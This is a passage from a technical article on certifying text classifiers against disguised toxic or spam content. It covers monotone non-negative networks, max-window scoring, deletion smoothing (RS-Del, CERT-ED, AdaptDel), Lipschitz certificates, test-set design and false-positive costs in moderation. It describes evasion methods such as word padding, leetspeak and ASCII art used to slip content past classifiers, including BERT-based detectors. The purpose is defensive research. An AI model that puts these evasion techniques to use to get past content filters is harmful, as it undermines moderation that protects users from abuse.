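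In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) train such classifiers by resetting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Friendly words end up with no weight, but they still affect *b*, which sets how much evidence of the bad class a message needs before the classifier flags it.

The researchers tested this on two collections of email, using spam filters that record which of the 10,000 most common words occur in a message. Spammers have long padded their messages with ordinary words. Adding seven words got every spam message in the 2006 collection past the unrestricted filters, and four were enough for the 2007 collection. No added word helped spam get past the filters with non-negative weights. The table shows how much worse these filters did on unpadded email.

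| Collection | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Spam caught, ordinary | Spam caught, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

False positives rose too. About two thirds of the messages in each collection were spam. If the test messages had the same mix, the reported precision implies that the non-negative filters flagged about 15% of legitimate email in 2006 and 7% in 2007. The ordinary 2007 filter flagged well under 1%. Such an increase would be hard to justify on a platform where only a few users pad their insults.

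### From word lists to neural networks

The same idea works in a neural network if every layer between the word features and the score has non-negative weights, because then a rise in any feature can only raise the score. A detector with several categories also needs an independent score for each one. If the scores for "insult", "threat" and "harmless" must add up to a fixed total, added text can raise the "harmless" score and lower the others.

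Fleshman and colleagues also tried a network that reads the raw bytes of a program and decides whether it is malware. The network slides small filters along the file and keeps only the highest value from each filter (max pooling). Content added at the end can raise these values but can't lower them. The network then combines the values into a score using only non-negative weights. Adding harmless content to malware got 95.4% of the files past an ordinary network and 0.6% past the one restricted to non-negative weights. The restriction reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%.

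The remaining 0.6% should have been impossible. The network needed files of a fixed length, so the software padded short files with a special symbol. Training had given this symbol a slight association with malware, so content added to a file lowered the score by replacing some of the symbols. The researchers suggest forcing the symbol's vector to zero. Text detectors often pad short inputs in the same way, so engineers who rely on a proof should check that it also covers steps outside the network, such as padding.

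Setting the negative weights of a BERT-family detector to zero would not make it monotone. In each layer, a word's new vector is an average over all the words in the input, with shares that add up to 1, so an added word reduces the shares of the others.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) also starts from strictly non-negative networks, then relaxes the restriction to recover accuracy. This may be a sensible compromise, but the proof no longer applies once some weights can be negative.

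### The highest-scoring window

Cutting a post into overlapping sections, or windows, and acting on the highest score gives most of the same protection with an existing detector *f*:

*F*(*x*) = max(*f*(*w*₁), *f*(*w*₂), …, *f*(*w*ₘ))

If a user adds text before or after a message, the original windows remain, so the maximum score can't fall. A majority vote over the windows would instead let padding push the result towards "harmless", because each window of padding would count as a vote for it. The detector that scores the windows can be BERT or a rented service.

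The proof depends on how the platform cuts the windows. If a new window starts only at every tenth word, three words of padding at the front shift all the cuts, and the original windows disappear. A window therefore has to start at every word. Windows of exactly 20 words also fail to isolate short insults. Once a user has padded "You are an idiot", every window that contains it also contains 16 other words. Scoring every stretch of up to 20 words solves this, but a 100-word post has 1,810 such stretches, compared with 81 of exactly 20 words.

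This guarantee doesn't cover padding between the words of an insult. The word-weight classifier's guarantee does, since that classifier ignores word order.

Fleshman and colleagues compare their non-negative filter with a related spam defence published in 2008 by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge. The older defence uses multiple-instance learning, which trains a classifier on messages divided into parts and treats a message as spam if any part is spam. On padded messages from the 2006 collection, the 2008 defence caught 74.3% of the spam, and 77.2% of its flags were correct. The non-negative filter caught 82.0%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct, even though the attacker knew all its weights.

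The main drawback of taking a maximum is false positives. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, the platform would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, of harmless posts with 20 windows. The last column of the table shows the per-window false positive rate that would limit wrongly flagged posts to 1% of harmless posts.

| Independent windows in the post | Harmless posts flagged, at 1% per window | Per-window rate needed for 1% of posts |
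|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |

Errors within one post are probably related, so these figures are rough. For 20 windows with a 1% error rate each, the chance of at least one error is between 1%, if the errors always coincide, and 20%, if they never do.

Setting a higher threshold for longer posts could correct for this, but it would let users escape detection by padding their posts. The platform therefore needs a single threshold that suits the longest post it allows, so this method works better for chat messages than for long forum posts.

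### Why no context can excuse a word

If a classifier is monotone under added words, adding words to a flagged text can't remove the flag. So if it flags "You are an idiot", it must also flag "You are not an idiot", "He wrote 'You are an idiot' under my photo" and "Never tell a child 'You are an idiot'". Better training data can't prevent this, because it follows from the definition. The people affected include those who report abuse or speak up against it, and a toxicity filter shouldn't silence them.

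This objection matters less for spam and malware, where few legitimate senders have a reason to quote the bad material. The design could therefore harm toxicity classifiers more than the email results suggest, though Fleshman and colleagues didn't test toxic comments.

One response is to accept a weaker guarantee and have the platform score whole sentences instead of all short stretches. Added sentences still can't lower the score, but padding within a sentence can. With whole sentences, the detector can take into account the "not" in "You are not an idiot" and the "He called me" in "He called me an idiot". An insult quoted in full as its own sentence still causes a false positive.

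The platform could also combine two models. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the unrestricted model in normal operation and switching to the restricted one when there are signs of an attack. A toxicity filter could run both all the time and take

score = max(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*))

where *f* is an ordinary detector and *g* is a monotone one that gives high scores only to threats and slurs that context rarely excuses. No amount of padding can bring the result below *g*(*x*), and *f* can still judge milder words in context. The platform might send posts that only *g* flags to a moderator and not remove them automatically.

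Context that the sender can't invent is also safer to rely on. When someone quotes another user through the site's reply button, the platform can check that the quoted words come from an earlier post and leave them out of the score. An insult with "he said" typed in front of it would still be scored. These combinations are suggestions, and their false-positive rates on toxic comments are unknown.

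### Counting edits

Monotone classifiers do not protect against disguised spelling. Writing "id10t" for "idiot" removes one word and adds another, so the weight of "idiot" no longer counts toward the score. Researchers use a guarantee based on edit distance for spelling.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. With characters as units, "idiot" is two edits from "id10t", one from "idot" and four from "iiiddioot". With words as units, "You are an idiot" is one edit from "You are an id10t".

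A certificate of radius *r* for a text *x* is a proof that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within *r* edits of *x*.

Unlike a normaliser's rules, the guarantee doesn't depend on a list of known disguises. It covers every possible edit, up to a maximum number of edits, *r*, that the platform has to work out separately for each text.

### Smoothing by deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain certificates by deleting parts of the input at random. They developed the method for malware, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted it to text. For a post, it works like this:

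1. Delete each word with a fixed probability *p*, for example 0.9, independently of the others.
2. Classify what is left with an ordinary detector, which engineers have fine-tuned on texts with words missing.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and give the post the label that wins the most votes.
4. Draw another 4,000 shortened versions and calculate a cautious lower estimate *μ* of the winning label's share.
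5. Convert *μ* into a radius.

The last step works because two posts that differ only in certain words become identical once those words are gone. Suppose a user replaces *r* words. With probability *p*^*r*, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is equally likely to have come from the original. In the other cases, the proof assumes the worst, namely that the detector's answer always changes. The winning label's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*^*r*. With two labels, it keeps its majority as long as *μ* − (1 − *p*^*r*) is above one half, so

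*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *μ*) / log *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of edits, although the method itself only deletes.

With *p* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.99, the formula gives log 0.51 / log 0.9 = 6.4, so the radius is six words. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6.6, which also rounds down to six. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate. At 95%, the maximum is 13 words, but the detector then has to classify the text from a twentieth of it.

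On malware, Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test files the verdict was correct and provably stayed the same under any 128 single-byte edits. Certificates for text are much smaller. The table gives results from CERT-ED, with RoBERTa as the detector. The median radius is the number of word edits the certificate covers for a typical text.

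| Task | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Deletion rate | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

The spam result is impressive because at least half of the emails reached the largest radius possible at that deletion rate and accuracy hardly changed. Results were much worse for film reviews, which are about as long as the emails. Huang and colleagues point out that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while detecting fake news typically relies on broader features of the text. They don't say so, but the high radius for spam suggests that spam detection relies on broader features too.

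Smoothing also made the detector harder to fool beyond the certified radius. A program that misspells words cut accuracy on spam from 97.6% to 80.2% for ordinary RoBERTa and from 97.2% to 94.3% for the smoothed version. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 30.0% without smoothing and still fell from 87.9% to 49.9% with it. Attempts still running after ten minutes were stopped and counted as failures, which favours the smoothed version because it runs the detector many times for each answer.

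### Short insults

None of the text collections in CERT-ED consists of toxic comments. Such comments probably resemble film reviews more than spam, but many are far shorter. At a deletion rate of 90%, "You are an idiot" loses all four words in 66% of the samples, and "idiot" survives in only 10%. If the detector needs that word to recognize the insult, "toxic" gets at most a tenth of the votes, and the smoothed classifier misses the insult even though it is undisguised.

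A lower deletion rate would let the classifier catch the insult, but no method could certify that result against even a one-word change, because "You are an angel" is one word away and is harmless. Huang and colleagues make the same point with "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". In general, if two texts have different correct labels and are *d* edits apart, their radii must add up to less than *d*, or some text between them would need both labels. The same limit applies when edits are counted in characters. "Moron" and "maroon" are both one edit from "maron", so an accurate classifier can't have certificates of radius 1 for both.

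Engineers can strengthen the guarantee for one label by weakening it for the other. RS-Del allows a different threshold for each label, so a platform could flag a post when 10% of the votes are toxic. The 1.5 in the formula then becomes 1.1, and at *p* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.99 the radius for a toxic post rises from 6 to 20. On one malware collection, this kind of adjustment raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as many as 582 without lowering accuracy. The adjustment suits moderation because users may want a toxic post to pass as harmless but rarely want the reverse. For toxic comments, engineers would have to measure how many more harmless posts the lower threshold flags.

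*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. Apart from a minimum rate, it deletes each word of an *n*-word text with probability 1 − *k*/*n*, which leaves about *k* words however long the text is. With *k* = 22, a 440-word email loses 95% of its words and a 220-word email loses 90%. The average radius grew by more than half over four collections, one of them spam, while accuracy stayed within two points of the older methods' accuracy. The gain comes mostly from long texts, so the method does little for short ones such as a four-word insult.

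Running a detector 1,000 times per post takes a lot of computation, even on shortened text. The platform still has to do these runs and take a vote, because the proof applies to the majority verdict and not to the detector's answer on the full post. It can skip the other 4,000 runs in daily use, because it needs them only to calculate the radius, which it can do beforehand on a test set.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

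Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid random sampling. They build a network whose output can change by only a limited amount for each edited character. Let *g*(*x*) be the gap between the scores of the winning label and the runner-up. If one edit can change the gap by at most *G*, known as the Lipschitz constant, then *r* edits can change it by at most *r* · *G*, and the radius is

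*r* = ⌊*g*(*x*) / *G*⌋

With a gap of 2.5 and *G* = 1, no two edits can change the verdict. Each layer has a limit on how much it can amplify a difference in its input, and *G* is the product of these limits. During training, each layer's output is divided by its limit, which keeps *G* at 1 or below. The certificate then takes one run of the network and holds with certainty, whereas deletion smoothing has a small chance of overestimating the radius.

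The certificates still cover very few edits. On news topics, the most accurate version classified 74.8% of texts correctly and had a certificate for one character edit on 38.8% and for two edits on 13.9%. Testing every possible single edit showed that 62.1% were safe, so the calculation misses much of the network's robustness. On single sentences from film reviews, the best figures were 18.7% for one edit and 1.8% for two, with an accuracy of about 70%. The same kind of network reached at least 86% accuracy with ordinary training, but then no sentence had a certificate.

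This method doesn't work for BERT-family detectors. Editing one character can change several tokens, and there is no fixed limit on how much BERT's attention layers can amplify a difference. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe both as open problems, and the October 2026 survey *Lipschitz Thinking* still describes their work as a first step for language. Newer certificates for language models can have a narrower scope. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) covers only word replacements, so its guarantee doesn't hold if even one word is inserted.

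### Many edits, still readable

Edit distance is a poor measure of how hard a text is to read. The table lists some ways of writing "You are an idiot" that a person could still understand, with the edit distance of each from the original.

| Change | Edits in characters | Edits in words |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" becomes "id10t" | 2 | 1 |
| Spaces between the letters of "idiot" | 4 | 5 |
| Fifty harmless words in front | about 280 | 50 |
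| "idiot" in ASCII art, each letter 5 lines high and 6 characters wide | about 150 | depends on the spacing |

A certificate for six word edits covers only the first two rows, if the classifier can produce one for such a short post. To keep a majority after fifty added words, deletion smoothing would need *p*⁵⁰ to be above one half, which means deleting at least 98.6% of the words. On average, less than one of the padded post's 54 words would remain.

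Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits, and their AdaptDel paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. Edit distance can also be small when the meaning changes greatly, since one added "not" reverses a sentence.

A platform can close some of these gaps by combining methods. A window maximum gives an exact guarantee against the fifty words placed in front, and would do the same for five thousand. A normaliser can undo "id10t" before smoothing begins. If it handles each word separately, it can't turn one word edit into two, so the certificate remains valid, and the disguises it can undo no longer use up any of the radius.

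The platform could also apply smoothing to each sentence and use the highest score. If the sentence containing the insult has a certificate of radius *r*, the post stays flagged after up to *r* edits to that sentence, no matter how many sentences are added around it, provided the platform still divides the post at the same places. But for a one-word insult, *r* is zero when the units are words. None of these proofs cover rearranged layout, so the platform has to restore the reading order before any of them apply.

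## How should a defence be tested, and what does it cost ordinary users?

A certificate covers a few edits to one post. A platform also needs to know how many disguised insults its defence will miss in future posts and how many harmless posts it will flag. Researchers often split one collection of disguised comments at random, which makes the test easier than real moderation because the training and test sets contain the same disguises and many of the same insults.

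### Keeping the test unfamiliar

Engineers should keep whole disguise families out of training and hold out closely related ones together, such as DynEscape's two kinds of padding.

The disguised words should also differ between training and testing. Kang and colleagues kept DynEscape's training and test comments separate, but they chose the words to disguise in both sets from a single list of about 5,600. A detector can therefore do well partly by learning what those particular words look like in disguise. Berezin and colleagues found this problem with ASCII art, where their Llama model did better on new fonts than on new phrases. Engineers can avoid it by dividing the insults into two lists before disguising any of them and using one list only for testing. They should then report four scores.

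| Test samples | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Familiar disguise, familiar insult | The training failed |
| Familiar disguise, new insult | The detector memorised particular words |
| New disguise, familiar insult | The detector memorised particular spellings |
| New disguise, new insult | Either or both, and users may write posts like these next |

### Checking samples with readers

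A disguised insult belongs in the test only if people can read it and still find it toxic. To check this, engineers can show people the disguised version without the original, ask them to write down what it says, and then ask whether it is toxic.

Unreadable samples make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector flags 600 of 1,000 samples, and 200 of those it misses are unreadable. Its reported detection rate is 60%, but it catches 600 / 800 = 75% of the readable insults, which are the ones that could hurt somebody.

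*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is an example of careful labelling. The researchers wrote 3,901 short test cases for hate speech detectors and had five trained annotators judge each one. At least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers dropped the other 22 cases and any others built from the same sentence templates, 173 in all.

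### Disguises that people wrote

Programs produced most of the disguises in the studies so far. Ye, Le and Lee (2025), in *NoisyHate*, argue that such disguises lack some traits of those people write, and offer a test set of human-written spellings instead. According to their preprint, *NoisyHate* (2023), they collected altered spellings from social media and used them to disguise one word in each sentence. Five crowd workers judged whether the altered word could stand in for the ordinary one. Quality checks reduced the set from 2,120 sentences to 1,707 and then 1,339.

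So people wrote the spellings, but the researchers chose where to put them. The workers didn't judge whether the sentences were toxic. The toxicity labels come from the Jigsaw comments that the sentences are based on, and they can be too high. For example, the sample entry on NoisyHate's data catalogue page, *Noisy_Hate_Data*, is "this is pretty much exactly how i feel daaammnn". It has a toxicity score of 0.7 and an insult score of only 0.2, and many platforms would be right to publish it.

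Perspective detected 67.2% of the sentences in NoisyHate, the most of any of the original detectors, and a BERT detector detected 55.7%. Every sentence in the set counts as toxic, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%.

That makes it hard to compare NoisyHate, where Perspective's detection rate was 67.2%, with DynEscape, where its accuracy was 64.7% and about half the comments are harmless. If Perspective flagged none of DynEscape's harmless comments, it caught only 29% of the toxic ones. To have caught 67.2% of the toxic ones, it would have to have wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless ones. DynEscape is therefore probably much harder. Its program disguised a fifth of the words in a comment, compared with one word per sentence in NoisyHate.

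Kang and colleagues trained ContiGuard on DynEscape and tested it on NoisyHate. Even the version that runs without a language model beat Perspective's 67.2% and gpt-4o-mini's 80.1%. ContiGuard also scored higher on NoisyHate than on DynEscape for every amount of training data they tried. This suggests that training on generated disguises, like those in DynEscape, can prepare a detector for human ones, like those in NoisyHate.

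ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate with about 20% to 60% of the training data than with all of it. Kang and colleagues blame DynEscape's extreme disguises. That's plausible, but the detectors trained on less data may also have flagged text more readily. On a test set with no harmless text, this would raise their scores and make them appear to generalise better. Running them on harmless posts with human misspellings would show whether they were over-flagging.

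### Harmless posts that resemble abuse

The harmless examples in a test should include disguised text, ordinary posts with unusual spelling ("gr8 game") and posts that mention abuse without being abusive.

HateCheck is useful for the last kind. It has 29 tests, 18 with hateful text and 11 with harmless text that closely resembles it. "I love immigrants", for example, differs by one word from its hateful counterpart. Five of the hateful tests alter the spelling by swapping letters, dropping letters, joining words, adding spaces or using leetspeak. Other tests cover negation, as in "We shouldn't let [group] suffer", and counter-speech, in which someone quotes or describes abuse to object to it.

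Röttger and colleagues ran the tests in late 2020 and early 2021 on Perspective, on a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and on BERT detectors fine-tuned on two collections of tweets. The table combines the five spelling tests into one number and the two counter-speech tests into another.

| Detector | Respelled hate caught | Harmless negation flagged | Counter-speech flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged |
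|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 76% | 96% | 83% | 72% |
| BERT, first collection | 57% | 87% | 72% | 60% |
| BERT, second collection | 47% | 88% | 68% | 67% |
| SiftNinja | 13% | 4% | 20% | 81% |

Perspective did by far the best on spelling, but it also wrongly flagged the most counter-speech. SiftNinja appears to avoid penalising people who object to abuse, but mostly because it flagged hardly anything, catching only 9% of all the hateful cases. These detectors are old and the figures shouldn't be used to judge current ones, but they show how misleading the first column would be without the others.

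HateCheck's spelling tests contain only hateful text, so a detector that flagged every misspelling would pass them all. An engineer could fill this gap by adding disguised counter-speech, such as "Stop calling my sister an id10t". A normaliser changes "id10t" to "idiot", and a detector that can't recognise counter-speech will then flag the post. Without the normaliser, the detector might have missed the word and let the post through. A better defence against disguise can therefore increase wrongful flags even when it restores every word correctly.

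### Several wordings and informed testers

If the defence is a prompt, engineers should run the whole test with several wordings of the prompt and report the range of results, since a single wording can do well by luck.

A fixed test also gets easier as developers learn what is in it. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good score shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness, and suggest "live" test sets that people keep extending.

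The people testing a defence should know how it works, because users trying to evade it may learn this too. Roblox users, for example, learned a good deal about the filter just by watching which messages it masked. A platform can tell a separate team which disguise families it trained on and which characters its normaliser replaces, then give the team a fixed number of attempts to get each message past the classifier. Readers then check the messages that get through, so that unreadable ones don't count as successes.

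The team should report the share of messages for which at least one attempt got through. If the detector catches 80% of disguised insults and attempts are independent, a user who tries three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the user learns from failures and the detector may have the same blind spot each time, so the team has to measure this share rather than calculate it from the detection rate.

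### One hundred insults in 100,000 posts

An 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate sound good. What they mean for users depends on how rare disguised insults are. If a platform receives 100,000 posts and 100 of them are disguised insults, the detector correctly flags 80. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 harmless posts. The share of flags that are right is

80 / (80 + 999) = 7.4%

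More than nine in ten flagged posts are harmless. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| All 100 insults detected | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Half the posts are disguised insults | 40,000 | 500 | 98.8% |

Detecting every disguised post hardly helps, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value makes a large difference. The mix of posts in the last row is close to that in DynEscape. The same detector would seem almost flawless on such a test set, even though most of the posts it flagged on the platform would be false positives.

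Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless posts. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless posts, its true false-positive rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Each DynEscape test set has about 647 harmless comments, so even a perfect result there would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.46%, or about 460 false flags in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless posts with no errors.

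### Whose posts are wrongly flagged

A platform can reduce false flags by applying the defence only to posts that look unusual. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 posts do, including all 100 disguised insults. If the defence flags 80 of the insults and 10% of the 2,900 harmless posts, it makes 290 false flags, and 22% of its flags are correct. The false-positive rate over all harmless posts is only 0.29%, but it is 10% for those that look unusual, and some people write that way in every message. Platforms should therefore measure false positives separately for the groups a defence is likely to affect.

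The evidence is strongest for people who quote or denounce abuse, because HateCheck directly tests posts like theirs. Röttger and colleagues included these tests partly because staff at organisations that monitor online hate had raised the problem. One said that people who quote somebody to call that person out "will get picked up by the system".

There is less evidence about dialect. HateCheck has no dialect tests, but its tests of reclaimed slurs are similar, since the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly term within a community. In 19 cases, a speaker uses a form of an anti-black slur in this friendly way. Perspective, SiftNinja and one BERT detector flagged all 19, while the other BERT detector flagged two. The two BERT detectors have the same design, so the difference comes from their training data. These cases test vocabulary, so they don't show how detectors handle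 dialect spellings such as "dat" for "that". A spelling corrector would treat those spellings as errors, and a detector trained on disguised text might treat them as signs of evasion.

Rules that replace look-alike characters can harm users who write in other scripts, for example by turning the letters of Russian or Greek words into Latin ones. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It adapts the spelling tests to the Arabic and Mandarin scripts and keeps the counter-speech tests, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. A platform could start from these tests but would have to add harmless posts that mix scripts, such as an English sentence containing a Russian name in Cyrillic.

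HateCheck has no tests for ASCII art or decorative Unicode letters either. The closest evidence is that Phi-3.5, which caught all the toxic ASCII art in Berezin and colleagues' tests, also flagged harmless text. To find out how its defence handles decorated usernames or drawings of cats, a platform should test it on a few thousand examples from its own users.

### Over-removal and missed abuse

Civil-liberties groups have argued for years that automated filters need outside checks. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that their digital-rights organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called in 2020 for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal. Their follow-up, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026), opens with leaked Meta documents about mistakes made by the company's algorithms for detecting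 terrorist content.

Defences against disguised text can make it harder for users to understand why a post was removed. Users can usually guess the reason when a filter removes a post because of a word they typed, but they may have no idea what went wrong when the cause is a program that rewrote the text first, or a picture of the post that resembled something else. An appeal isn't much use unless the platform shows the text it classified.

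Targets of abuse can reply that missed abuse silences users too, by driving them out of the conversation. Moderators can restore a deleted post on appeal, but they can't undo the harm of a threat that someone has already read. Detectors can also fail some groups more than others. One of the BERT detectors tested in HateCheck misclassified 65% of the template cases about women, compared with 26% to 31% of the same cases about the other six groups. Most of these cases are hateful, though some are harmless, so this detector would have missed much more of the abuse aimed at women than of the abuse aimed at the other groups. Most of the staff whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed had been targets of online hate.

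Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends on the harm at stake. In the example, removing every flagged post would silence 999 harmless messages to stop 80 insults. That is hard to justify for ordinary insults but easier for threats or for messages to children, particularly if the platform only hides the post until somebody has looked at it.

### Publish, review or remove

A simple calculation shows when a human should decide. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged post really is toxic, *M* the harm of publishing a toxic post, *W* the harm of removing a harmless one, and *R* the cost of a review. If reviewers decide correctly, the expected costs are

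publish: *p* · *M*  
remove: (1 − *p*) · *W*  
review: *R*

Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*W*. The ranges below set the loss from a review at 1 unit and use invented values for the harms.

| Flagged post | Harm if missed | Harm if wrongly removed | Send to review when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insult | 10 | 10 | 10% to 90% |
| Threat | 100 | 10 | 1% to 90% |
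| Insult inside a possible quotation | 10 | 50 | 10% to 98% |

At a *p* of 7.4%, the platform should review a possible threat but publish a possible insult. If it took *p* from a test set that is half toxic, it would get 98.8% and remove all three kinds of post without review. So the platform has to estimate *p* from its own traffic.

It also needs separate estimates for posts that the detector flags as written and posts that it flags only after a repair, because the second kind of flag depends on the repair being right. An exact match with a known threat after one letter substitution may have a high enough *p* for automatic removal, but a flag based on one short window of a long post, or on a guess at a missing letter, probably doesn't.

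Reviewers need to see the post as readers would, next to the restored text and the surrounding messages, or they may repeat the program's mistake. Reviewing the 1,079 flagged posts in the example would take about nine hours at half a minute each. A platform without that much staff time can start with the posts with the highest *p* · *M*. In live chat, even a short delay can have the same effect as removing a message, so it may be better to deliver the doubtful message hidden and let the recipient decide whether to open it.

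Reviewing flagged posts shows how many flags are wrong, but it doesn't reveal the 20 insults the detector missed. These are scattered among 98,921 unflagged posts, and a random check of 1,000 would find at least one only about a fifth of the time. If the platform hears about most of them at all, it will be from the people they were aimed at, so it needs an easy way for those people to report a post and should add confirmed reports to the next test.
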